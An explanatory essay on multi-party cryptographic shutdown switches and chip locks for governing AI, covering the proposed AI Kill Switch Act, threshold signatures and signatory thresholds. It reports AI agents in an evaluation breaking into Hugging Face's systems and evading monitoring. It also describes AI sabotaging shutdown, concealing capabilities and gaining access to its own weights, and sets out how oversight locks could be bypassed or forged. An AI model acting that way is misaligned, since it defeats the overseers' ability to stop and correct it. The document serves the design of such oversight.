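# Multi-party computation and multi-signature shutdown switches for governing AI

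## Why one party should not hold the switch

An AI shutdown switch lets a person or institution halt a running AI system or the chips it runs on. Whoever controls the switch has power over the company that built the system and everyone who relies on it. A multi-party switch divides that power among several signatories, each with one share of the authority to approve or refuse an action. The usual rule is a k-of-n threshold, under which an action needs approval from at least k of the n signatories. If a developer, a regulator and an outside auditor share a switch under a 2-of-3 threshold, any two can act without the third, but none can act alone.

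Most of the tools for building such a switch come from cryptography, and many are in everyday use. Phones check a digital signature before they install an update, and cloud companies rent out processors with isolated areas that their own staff cannot read. Nobody appears to have combined these parts into a working multi-party switch for AI. Existing switches, and the one the US Congress is considering, give a single party full power to stop the AI.

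### The switches that developers hold

A large AI system runs on many computers at once, so it has no single plug to pull. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveys the layers of detection and response that developers have built instead. OpenAI rebuilt its layers after July 2026, when agents in one of its internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

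CyberScoop describes the half hour differently, reporting that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes and that the work pauses automatically if the issue stays unresolved. The difference matters if a responder fails to act, because an automatic pause would still stop the agent, while one that the responder has to order would not. According to Axios, OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the dependence on a responder in those cases.

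Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put more of its effort into detection. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, half escaped detection in all ten monitoring trials, and only eight were caught in every trial. A shutdown switch is of little use if its holder is never alerted. To act on an alert, an operator can use Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft division. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that an agent needs to reach other systems.

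OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends that security controls be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. This is sensible engineering because it makes one technical fault less likely to disable everything. But the same company runs the evaluation, employs the responders and decides whether an alarm is false.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before Congress would give the federal government its own power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft dated 13 July. The summary published on the day the bill was introduced, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the same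 division of powers.

The bill uses two tests to decide which developers it covers. The computing power that went into the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would not cover a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells nothing, or one that provides its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule every year, so the bill's coverage could change without a new vote in Congress.

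Developers inside the boundary would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, can order a stop but must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) lists all three officials as having authority to step in, but the legal text lets only the Secretary of Homeland Security give the order. The other two can object, but their objections have no legal effect. A 2-of-3 threshold would change the law by requiring any two of the three to agree to a stop.

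The trigger is a finding by the Secretary that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition takes in four kinds of event:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
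- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

All four exclude events within red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether this exclusion would keep the bill from covering an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which arguably rules out agents that have broken into another company's servers. But it does not limit "other structured testing" in the same way, and a developer's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

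Once the Secretary has issued an order, the developer must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry, and confirm that it has complied. The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request goes to the same Secretary, does not suspend the order, and counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The developer can also petition a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. The text does not specify when an order expires. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

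Under this scheme, the government could only order a shutdown, and the developer would carry it out. A $20 million daily fine would ruin a company at the bill's revenue floor of $500 million a year, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and could, in principle, pay the fine and keep running its system.

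None of this is law. On 26 November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and Lieu wanted a vote before the present Congress ends on 3 January. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also backed a mandatory switch in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. But the Senate blocked a related bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

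### Inaction and abuse

A single holder can fail to use the switch when it should. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's report. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call could have stopped the evaluation but decided that they did not need to. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which should help. But if the same staff dismissed the new alarm as they dismissed the old one, the agents would carry on under either account of the 30-minute rule.

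Giella quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who thinks the whole debate is misplaced because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. He may be right about what AI systems can do, but the June decision was a human failure that came after monitoring had worked, and better monitoring would not settle who gets to dismiss the warnings.

The Act would help here, since a developer's inaction would no longer be final, but it would also give a second party full power to stop a system, and so create a second opportunity for abuse. An official could use the switch for the government's own ends, such as slowing a company that had displeased it or favouring that company's rival. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure is "far more likely to be used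 in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems. His own example is milder: companies meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. No federal AI switch exists yet, so there is no record of abuse, and the case for worrying rests on how the bill arranges the power. One official would revise the law's scope, determine that an incident had happened, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal. The bill does require a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and the courts can step in, but all of these checks operate after the system has been shut down.

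Adding holders who can each act alone makes inaction less likely and abuse more likely. Requiring several holders to agree does the opposite. Any shared switch has to balance these two risks, and the right balance may be different for starting a system than for stopping it.

### A lock that needs every signature

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism called multiparty control, under which AI chips would run a large job only when all the designated parties had signed it. This reverses the default of the Kill Switch Act, under which a system runs until someone orders it to stop. If a signatory were distracted and failed to sign, the training run would not begin. The tradeoff is that each party could veto any large job.

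Chips are a natural place for the lock because they are physical objects whose owner can shut other people out, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. A few companies also control key steps in making chips. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of power.

Sastry and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, as a precedent. A crew that has the weapon but lacks the code cannot arm it. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept weapons on the territory of European allies and wanted to separate possession of a weapon from the power to use it. An owner of AI chips would be in a similar position, because it would have the hardware but share the authority over its use with others.

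The analogy with nuclear launch controls weakens at the top of the chain of command. American launch authority rests with the president alone, and requiring two officers to act together protects against a rogue officer without limiting the president's power. A developer and a regulator, or two governments, have no common superior who could order them to agree. A switch shared between them would divide power, which the nuclear lock never did, and its designers would have to plan for deadlock in a way the Pentagon did not.

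Sastry and colleagues present multiparty control as one of four illustrative ways in which chips could help enforce rules on AI, and say they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They also list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through chips. Requiring signatures from several parties addresses part of that risk, provided that the signatories are actually independent of one another.

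Engineers building such a lock would have to solve three problems that are easy to confuse: how several parties can approve an action, how they can compute on data they will not show one another, and how to make a machine follow the result.

### Approving an action jointly

The basic tool of approval is the public-key signature. Each signatory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signatory uses the private key to sign, and anyone can use the public key to check signatures but not to make new ones.

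A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how. Let the public key be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key the number 7, and the order "run job A" the number 2. To sign the order, the holder of the private key raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and divide by 33. The remainder is 2, the original order. If somebody swaps in a different order, the check fails. With numbers this small, it is easy to work out the private key from the public one. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and no one has a practical way to do that with ordinary computers.

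A multisignature is approval by several digital signatures, each checked against its own public key. A chip might store the public keys of a developer, a regulator and an auditor, along with a rule that any two signatures are enough. If an order arrives with valid signatures from the developer and the auditor, the job starts and the log records who approved it.

Secret sharing splits one secret into pieces, so that a set number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 threshold it uses a straight line. Say the secret is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The person who splits the secret picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

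f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The three shares are the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover it and read off the secret at x = 0. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through both that value at x = 0 and the holder's point. A threshold of three uses a parabola, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree.

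Secret sharing has a weakness as a way to protect a shutdown switch. To sign an order with a shared private key, a computer has to reassemble the key, so it briefly holds all of it. Whoever controls that computer can keep a copy and sign alone from then on.

### Computing jointly on private data

Multi-party computation, or MPC, lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three developers want to know how many large training runs they started in total last year, but none will reveal its own figure. The numbers are 5, 8 and 12. Each developer splits its number into three pieces. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the three pieces' sum give its number. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other developers.

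| Developer | True number | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 31 | 62 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 44 | 9 | 55 |
| C | 12 | 70 | 25 | 17 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 25 | 45 | 96 | 84 |

Each developer adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the sum. The announced sums are 45, 96 and 84, which add up to 225, and the last two digits, 25, are the answer. Developer A has seen the numbers 44 and 70 from its rivals, but it can't infer anything about the 8 and the 12 from them. It can work out from the total that the other two started 20 runs between them, and no protocol that reveals the total can prevent this. The method also doesn't detect false entries, so if B had entered 3 instead of 8, the total would have been wrong and nobody would have noticed.

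A threshold signature combines approval with computation. It is a single digital signature that k of n key-share holders produce jointly and that anyone can check against one public key. It is a form of MPC in which the output is a signature and the private inputs are the key shares. With the toy RSA key, for example, the private key 7 can be split into 3 and 4, with one part given to each of two signatories. The first raises the order, 2, to the 3rd power and gets 8. The second raises it to the 4th power and gets 16. Their product is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. This is the same signature that the undivided key produced, and nobody had to reassemble the key to make it. The example needs both signatories, but practical schemes add Shamir's idea to allow thresholds such as 2-of-3.

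People sometimes group federated learning with MPC because both keep data with its owners, but federated learning is a way of training a model, and it can leave one party in control of that training. Three hospitals, for example, might each compute a correction to a shared model from their own patients' records and send only the correction to a coordinator. If their corrections to one of the model's numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the coordinator applies the average, 0.4. In the usual arrangement, the coordinator can start or end the training whenever it likes, and it sees each hospital's correction unless the hospitals add an MPC protocol for the averaging.

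### Making the hardware follow the decision

A valid signature stops nothing unless a machine checks for it and the machine's owner cannot remove the check. One way to protect the check is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator. For example, a small program inside the TEE of a developer's server could count approved jobs and withhold the next one until it receives two signatures. The developer's administrators could still restart the server or cut its power, but if the TEE works as designed, they could not read the program's keys or change its count.

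The other signatories, who may be on another continent, need to know that this program is the one running. Remote attestation lets a device provide signed evidence about its software. The auditor sends the server a nonce, a number used once. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program in its TEE, attaches the nonce, and signs both with a key that its manufacturer built in. The auditor checks that the fingerprint matches the program that all parties approved, and the nonce shows that nobody has replayed an old answer. Attestation only identifies the program, so an approved program with a bug still passes the check.

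A TEE can also do some of the work of MPC, since parties can send their private figures to a program inside one and receive only the result. In the sum above, each developer had to trust only the arithmetic and the honesty of the entries, but with a TEE all three must trust the company that made the processor. If that company keeps copies of the built-in keys, it can forge an attestation for a server that runs no check at all, and so get around all five independent signatories of a switch.

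## Choosing what needs approval and from how many parties

Once a machine can check signatures, its designers have to decide which actions require them and how many are enough. So far, people have worked through these decisions only in theory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. Ansari placed joint approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", and left open what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

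### Which actions to lock

The most familiar candidate for multiparty approval is the start of a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes a multiparty lock on such runs among the features that an international agreement could require of advanced chips. The signatories would act before a dangerous model exists, and few companies would ever need their approval. A threshold, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training), determines which runs count as large. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it doesn't require anyone to approve the training run.

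The crudest way for a developer to stay under a threshold like this is to split up the run. Twenty jobs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 10²⁶, ten times the EU figure, but each job is only half of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that limits on individual chips would miss this unless somebody adds up the jobs across machines. Ansari lists four more loopholes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after training it below the threshold, and using the extra computation when the model answers questions instead of during training.

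Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add a subtler one. A "mixture of experts" consists of several neural networks, each handling some of the inputs. A chip that trains one of them cannot easily detect that it belongs to a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect that smaller experts would make the whole system less capable, so a lower threshold would partly solve the problem.

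An approval requirement for new training runs, at any threshold, does not help with a model that already exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an evaluation, so a lock on new training runs would not have stopped them.

A lock on continued chip operation requires each chip to have an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which it stops or slows down. The chip needs this licence for training, evaluation and everyday use alike, so splitting a job into twenty pieces does not avoid the requirement. The lock does not cover computation on chips that lack it, including all those already sold.

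Shutting down whole chips also stops harmless work, such as a hospital reading scans on the same chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes this objection to full-chip kill switches and argues for slowing chips by degrees. Ansari describes a cruder version from a RAND report, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that the chip always allows, such as jobs on very small clusters or running particular models that the authorities have signed as safe. But nobody could reliably correct the list later, so if a model on it turned out to be dangerous, the chips would keep running it.

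Signatories can also lock the model's weights. The chips would encrypt the weights as they leave the machine, and the model would run elsewhere only after the signatories released a key. This would stop a thief from running the model or a company from rushing to release it, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model on its own premises.

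The remaining lock controls changes to the rules, so it protects all the others. If a manufacturer can update a chip's control software by itself, it can lower the approval requirement from any two of three parties to any one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which the chip accepts a rule change only if enough of the parties named in advance authorise it, and different changes can require different parties. This lock does not prevent harmful conduct that the existing rules allow.

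Requiring every signatory to approve a training run lets the most cautious one block it. The same requirement for rule changes lets the signatory most tolerant of risk block a new restriction, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Requiring unanimity for everything would therefore make runs hard to start, but it would make it just as hard to ban a dangerous kind of run that the original rules had overlooked. The locks on training runs and on rule changes will probably need different thresholds.

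### What happens when signatories are silent

A dead-man's switch stops the system unless the signatories renew their approval. A stop command is a signed order to halt a system that would otherwise keep running. The choice between them matters little if all the signatories are alert and agree.

But suppose the threshold is 2-of-3 and a cyberattack knocks two signatories offline. A dead-man's switch would stop the chips when their current licence runs out, even if nothing is wrong with the AI. If shutdown instead requires a stop command, the chips keep running because the remaining signatory cannot halt them alone, however badly the AI behaves.

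Designers of chip locks have mostly preferred the dead-man's switch, because a hostile owner controls what reaches the chip and can block an "off" signal, but gains nothing by blocking a licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and without an internet connection. In Petrie's design, small circuits on the chip each keep a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls. A stolen chip hidden in a shielded room therefore works only until the allowance runs out.

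This also lets an attacker do damage by stopping the licences. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and that cutting the network would disable them until the operators found another way to deliver licences. Licences that last for days would give the operators time to do this, and he suggests using satellite links or even delivering the licences by hand.

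A stop command makes more sense when the owner is known and is likely to obey, as the AI Kill Switch Act assumes. If chips have been stolen or a government has left an agreement, only the dead-man's switch has much chance of working.

### Counting approvals and refusals

Say that chips keep running only if at least k of n signatories renew the licence. If r of them refuse, n − r are left to sign. The chips stop when n − r is smaller than k, and the smallest number of refusals that achieves this is

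r = n − k + 1.

With a 5-of-7 threshold, two refusals leave five signatures, and the renewal goes through. A third refusal stops it. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a decision at n − k, which is one too few.)

For no party to be able to start the system alone, k has to be at least 2. For no party to be able to stop it alone, n − k + 1 has to be at least 2, so k can be at most n − 1. Both conditions together are

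2 ≤ k ≤ n − 1,

and they have no solution unless n is at least 3. Two governments that share a switch between them are therefore stuck. With 1-of-2 either can keep the system running against the other's wishes, and with 2-of-2 either can shut it down.

In a group of n signatories, the number needed to approve an action and the number needed to stop it always add up to n + 1. If the group's size is fixed, making approval harder therefore makes stopping easier. Requiring five parties for each takes nine signatories. Likewise, if k signatories are needed to halt a system, any n − k + 1 can prevent the halt by doing nothing.

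The threshold also determines how well the switch tolerates absent signatories and stolen keys. Assume that each signatory is available on renewal day with probability 0.95, independently of the others. At 3-of-3, all three must be available, which has probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so renewal fails about 14% of the time. At 5-of-7, renewal fails only if three or more are missing. The probabilities that none, one or two are missing are 0.698, 0.257 and 0.041, so renewal fails 0.4% of the time.

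Suppose instead that an attacker has gained control of each signatory's key with probability 0.05, again independently. To forge an approval at 3-of-3, the attacker needs all three keys, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1.25 in 10,000. At 5-of-7, the attacker needs at least five. There are 21 ways to choose five signatories out of seven, so the probability of controlling exactly five keys is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95². The chance of controlling six or seven adds very little, and the total is about 6 in a million.

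| Threshold | Signatures to keep running | Refusals to stop | Can one party stop it alone? | Renewal fails | Forged approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 14% | 125 in a million |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | No | 0.7% | 7,250 in a million |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | No | 0.4% | 6 in a million |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a failed renewal about 20 times less likely but forgery 58 times more likely. A 5-of-7 arrangement has a lower risk of both than either of these, but it requires finding seven suitable signatories.

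Petrie and colleagues also consider a licence that any one of several governments could sign. With three governments, this is a 1-of-3 rule. A chip would stop only if all three refused to sign, whereas under 3-of-3 one refusal is enough. A single friendly government could therefore protect a user from the other two, but an attacker would need only one key and would have a 14% chance of getting one.

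### When signatories fail together

The small numbers in the table come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the signatories fail independently. Suppose all seven keep their keys in devices from one manufacturer, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker knows of a flaw that opens every device. The probability of a forged approval at 5-of-7 then rises from 6 in a million to about 1 in 100. It is about the same at 3-of-3, so the four extra signatories add almost no protection.

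A shared flaw may even be deliberate. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If every signatory relied on a standard with such a weakness, an agency that knew how to exploit it might not need to steal keys from seven places.

Sharing a government has a different effect, because one leader can direct several votes. If three of the signatories in a 5-of-7 scheme are agencies that answer to the same president, the president can stop the chips by telling all three to refuse, and needs only two more signatures to keep them running. Aarne and Petrie expect that states which split their votes among several representatives would be tempted to make them vote as a bloc. Designers should therefore count all signatories who answer to the same authority as a single party, and give that party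 at most two of the seven keys if it shouldn't be able to stop the system alone.

A shared source of information is harder to notice, because the signatories' keys and institutions can be entirely separate. If all seven depend on a safety report that the developer wrote, one error in it misleads them all into approving a run they would otherwise have refused. Sastry and colleagues recognise that signatories need to know enough about a run to judge it, and that some of this information is commercially sensitive. They suggest more research on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs would help with secrecy, but signatories who check the same proof would all still miss anything the claim leaves out. A second set of inspectors who choose their own questions would probably add more independence than an eighth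 signatory.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a switch of this kind in *d/acc* (January 2025). He was replying to critics who thought superintelligence might be only about six years away and that building defensive technology would not be enough. His first choice of regulation was legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time, to give humanity time to prepare.

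Each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all provided signatures every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not switch off one owner's hardware while leaving another's running.

Buterin argues that the switch would be useful if AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked a catastrophe, because people would then want to slow down. Until then, he thinks, having the switch would do developers little harm. He expects it to keep working as technology changes, because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of systems. In his view, cutting that power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people were able to stop a runaway AI.

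He also tries to keep the switch from spreading. Consumer devices are exempt, and because he does not aim for a 100% cut, nobody would need to put spy chips in laptops or coerce small countries. People would resist any extension to their own machines because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance.

Buterin's last argument is that the lock leaves no room to exempt a favoured user, because it accepts one set of signatures for all devices and inspectors could check the hardware at random. This matters to him because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. The lock has an advantage here over a legal order like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which an official can apply to one company and not another.

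The claim that an unused switch would do little harm is weaker. It depends on three international bodies signing on time every week, for years. If each body signed on time with probability 0.95, about seven renewals would fail in a year. For only one to fail, each body could miss no more than about one week in three years. Licences valid for more than a week would help, but they would also delay the start of a deliberate pause.

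Any of the three bodies could also stop the world's industrial AI on purpose by withholding its signature. Buterin wants a pause of one to two years, but under a 3-of-3 threshold it would last until the most reluctant body signed again, and that body could demand something in return. Because the signature is shared, a body that refused would also shut down its own backers' chips, which limits the temptation, though backers with few chips would lose little. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly bypasses the lock on its own chips and then withholds its signature to disable everybody else's.

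A 2-of-3 threshold would remove any single body's veto, but would also let two military-linked bodies keep the chips running over the civilian body's objection. A 5-of-7 threshold would better preserve Buterin's condition if three of the seven bodies were non-military. Any five signatures would then include at least one from a non-military body, and those three bodies could stop the chips by all withholding their signatures.

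The size of the cut depends on how many chips have the lock. If those chips supply 80% of the world's computing power, switching them all off cuts the total by 80%. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, whereas Buterin was writing for a world in which the danger might be five years away. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that licensing through firmware, the control software on existing chips, could be ready within a year, though a well-funded attacker might be able to tamper with it.

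Even a cut as large as Buterin wants would undo only a few years of growth in computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that pace, losing 90% of it would return developers to the level of about 20 months earlier, and losing 99% to about 40 months earlier, but they would keep the better algorithms they had found since. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. It is a reasonable way to gain a year or two, but the 3-of-3 threshold seems to me the wrong choice.

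### The unilateralist's curse and the problem of vetoes

When any member of a group can take an action alone, the group acts too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped there, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and it took only one who misjudged the risk to cause this damage.

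Their model has N people who all want what is best for the world. The action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate comes out positive goes ahead. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, the probability that a given person wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the probability that at least one of the N does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

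Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical mistake in judging it. One person working alone acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five, even if none of them is selfish or reckless.

A threshold requiring three of the five to agree cuts the chance of going ahead with the same bad action from 58% to 3%. This is a good argument against letting each AI developer decide alone whether a risky training run is safe.

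Requiring unanimity creates the opposite risk. If an action has a value of +1 and all five people must approve it, the chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the curse, in which one party can block what everyone else rightly wants. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some of those vetoes, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues propose majority voting as one remedy. Requiring approval from three of the five people keeps the chance of error at 3% in both directions.

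Sastry and colleagues have the same worry about a shared lock on training runs, which could "concentrate enormous power" in every party with a veto. They point out that well-meant efforts to give many groups a veto have blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the goals behind the veto.

Aarne and Petrie offer two replies. One is to accept the veto, because if advanced AI could endanger everyone, perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties. They think this would be more workable if the veto covered only chips for research and development, while chips that run approved models kept working. I find this persuasive for a small group of major powers but much less so for a long list of signatories, since each additional party with a veto might refuse by mistake.

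Aarne and Petrie's other reply is to require every party's signature for new rules but let a majority extend the old ones. If the rules on a chip expired after three months and every party had to agree on what came next, one party could threaten to let all the chips lock. Under their proposal, a deadlock over new rules would preserve the status quo instead of locking the chips. But with three parties, two could still refuse an extension together and make demands of the third. And if an extension needed too few signatures, a small group could publicly accept stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and go on using them in its own data centres.

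*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a fairer vote might have included outsiders. They add that unilateral action may have done good in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. The objection has less force against a lock on large training runs, because a lone dissenter seldom has the thousands of chips and the backing of a very rich company that a frontier run needs.

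Another critic, in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people mistakenly treat the curse as a flaw in all agents, even fully rational ones. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could avoid it without a vote by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a person should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. Similarly, if two signatories are ready to approve and a third can veto, the third should suspect that its own alarm is mistaken. This is good advice, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, and a switch should not depend on people following it.

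A majority threshold makes sense when a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do equal damage, but often they do not. With seven signatories and the same assumptions as before, a 5-of-7 threshold lets a bad action through about 0.16% of the time and blocks a good one about 8.5% of the time. A 3-of-7 threshold reverses the two figures. For a training run that might do irreversible harm, where refusal mostly costs time, 5-of-7 is easy to defend. For the chips that process a hospital's scans, 3-of-7 may be safer.

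## Creating, holding and replacing the shared keys

A 5-of-7 threshold offers no protection if one administrator generated all seven keys on a laptop and kept a copy. How the signatories create, store and pass on their keys matters as much as the threshold. Designers can learn from the operators of the internet's naming system, who have shared control of its most important key since 2010, and from three failures of shared custody in which cryptocurrency companies lost more than $2 billion.

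### Making a key that nobody has seen

Shamir's method hides a secret in a line, and any two points on the line recover it. Take a 2-of-3 threshold, the secret 5 and the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x,

keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Signatories A, B and C receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. To recover the secret, signatories i and j multiply i's share by j/(j − i), multiply j's share by i/(i − j), and add the results:

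- A and B: 2 × 8 − 1 × 11 = 5
- B and C: 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5
- A and C: (3 × 8 − 1 × 14) / 2 = 5

The multipliers, or weights, depend only on who takes part, so the signatories can work them out without seeing one another's shares.

Whoever drew the line knows the 5 and could sign alone. Distributed key generation removes the need for such a person. Each signatory draws its own secret line, keeps one point and sends one to each of the others. Everyone then adds up the points they hold.

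| Signatory | Its secret line | Point for A | Point for B | Point for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 6x | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| B | 9 + 2x | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 9 + 12x | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Sum (remainder after division by 17) | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The sums are the same three shares as before, but nobody drew the line 5 + 3x and nobody has seen the 5.

A dishonest signatory could send points that do not lie on one line, and the group would end up with shares that don't fit together. To prevent this, each signatory publishes its line in disguise. In this example, it disguises a number by raising 8 to that power and keeping the remainder after division by 103. A's numbers, 4 and 6, become 79 and 9. B received the point 16, so it works out 8¹⁶, which leaves 13. It then works out 79 × 9², which also leaves 13, so the point really is on A's line. (The two kinds of remainder fit together because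 the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps.)

Multiplying the three disguised constants gives the group's public key, 14, which is the disguised form of 5. As with the toy RSA key, the 5 is easy to find only because the numbers are so small.

### Signing without assembling the key

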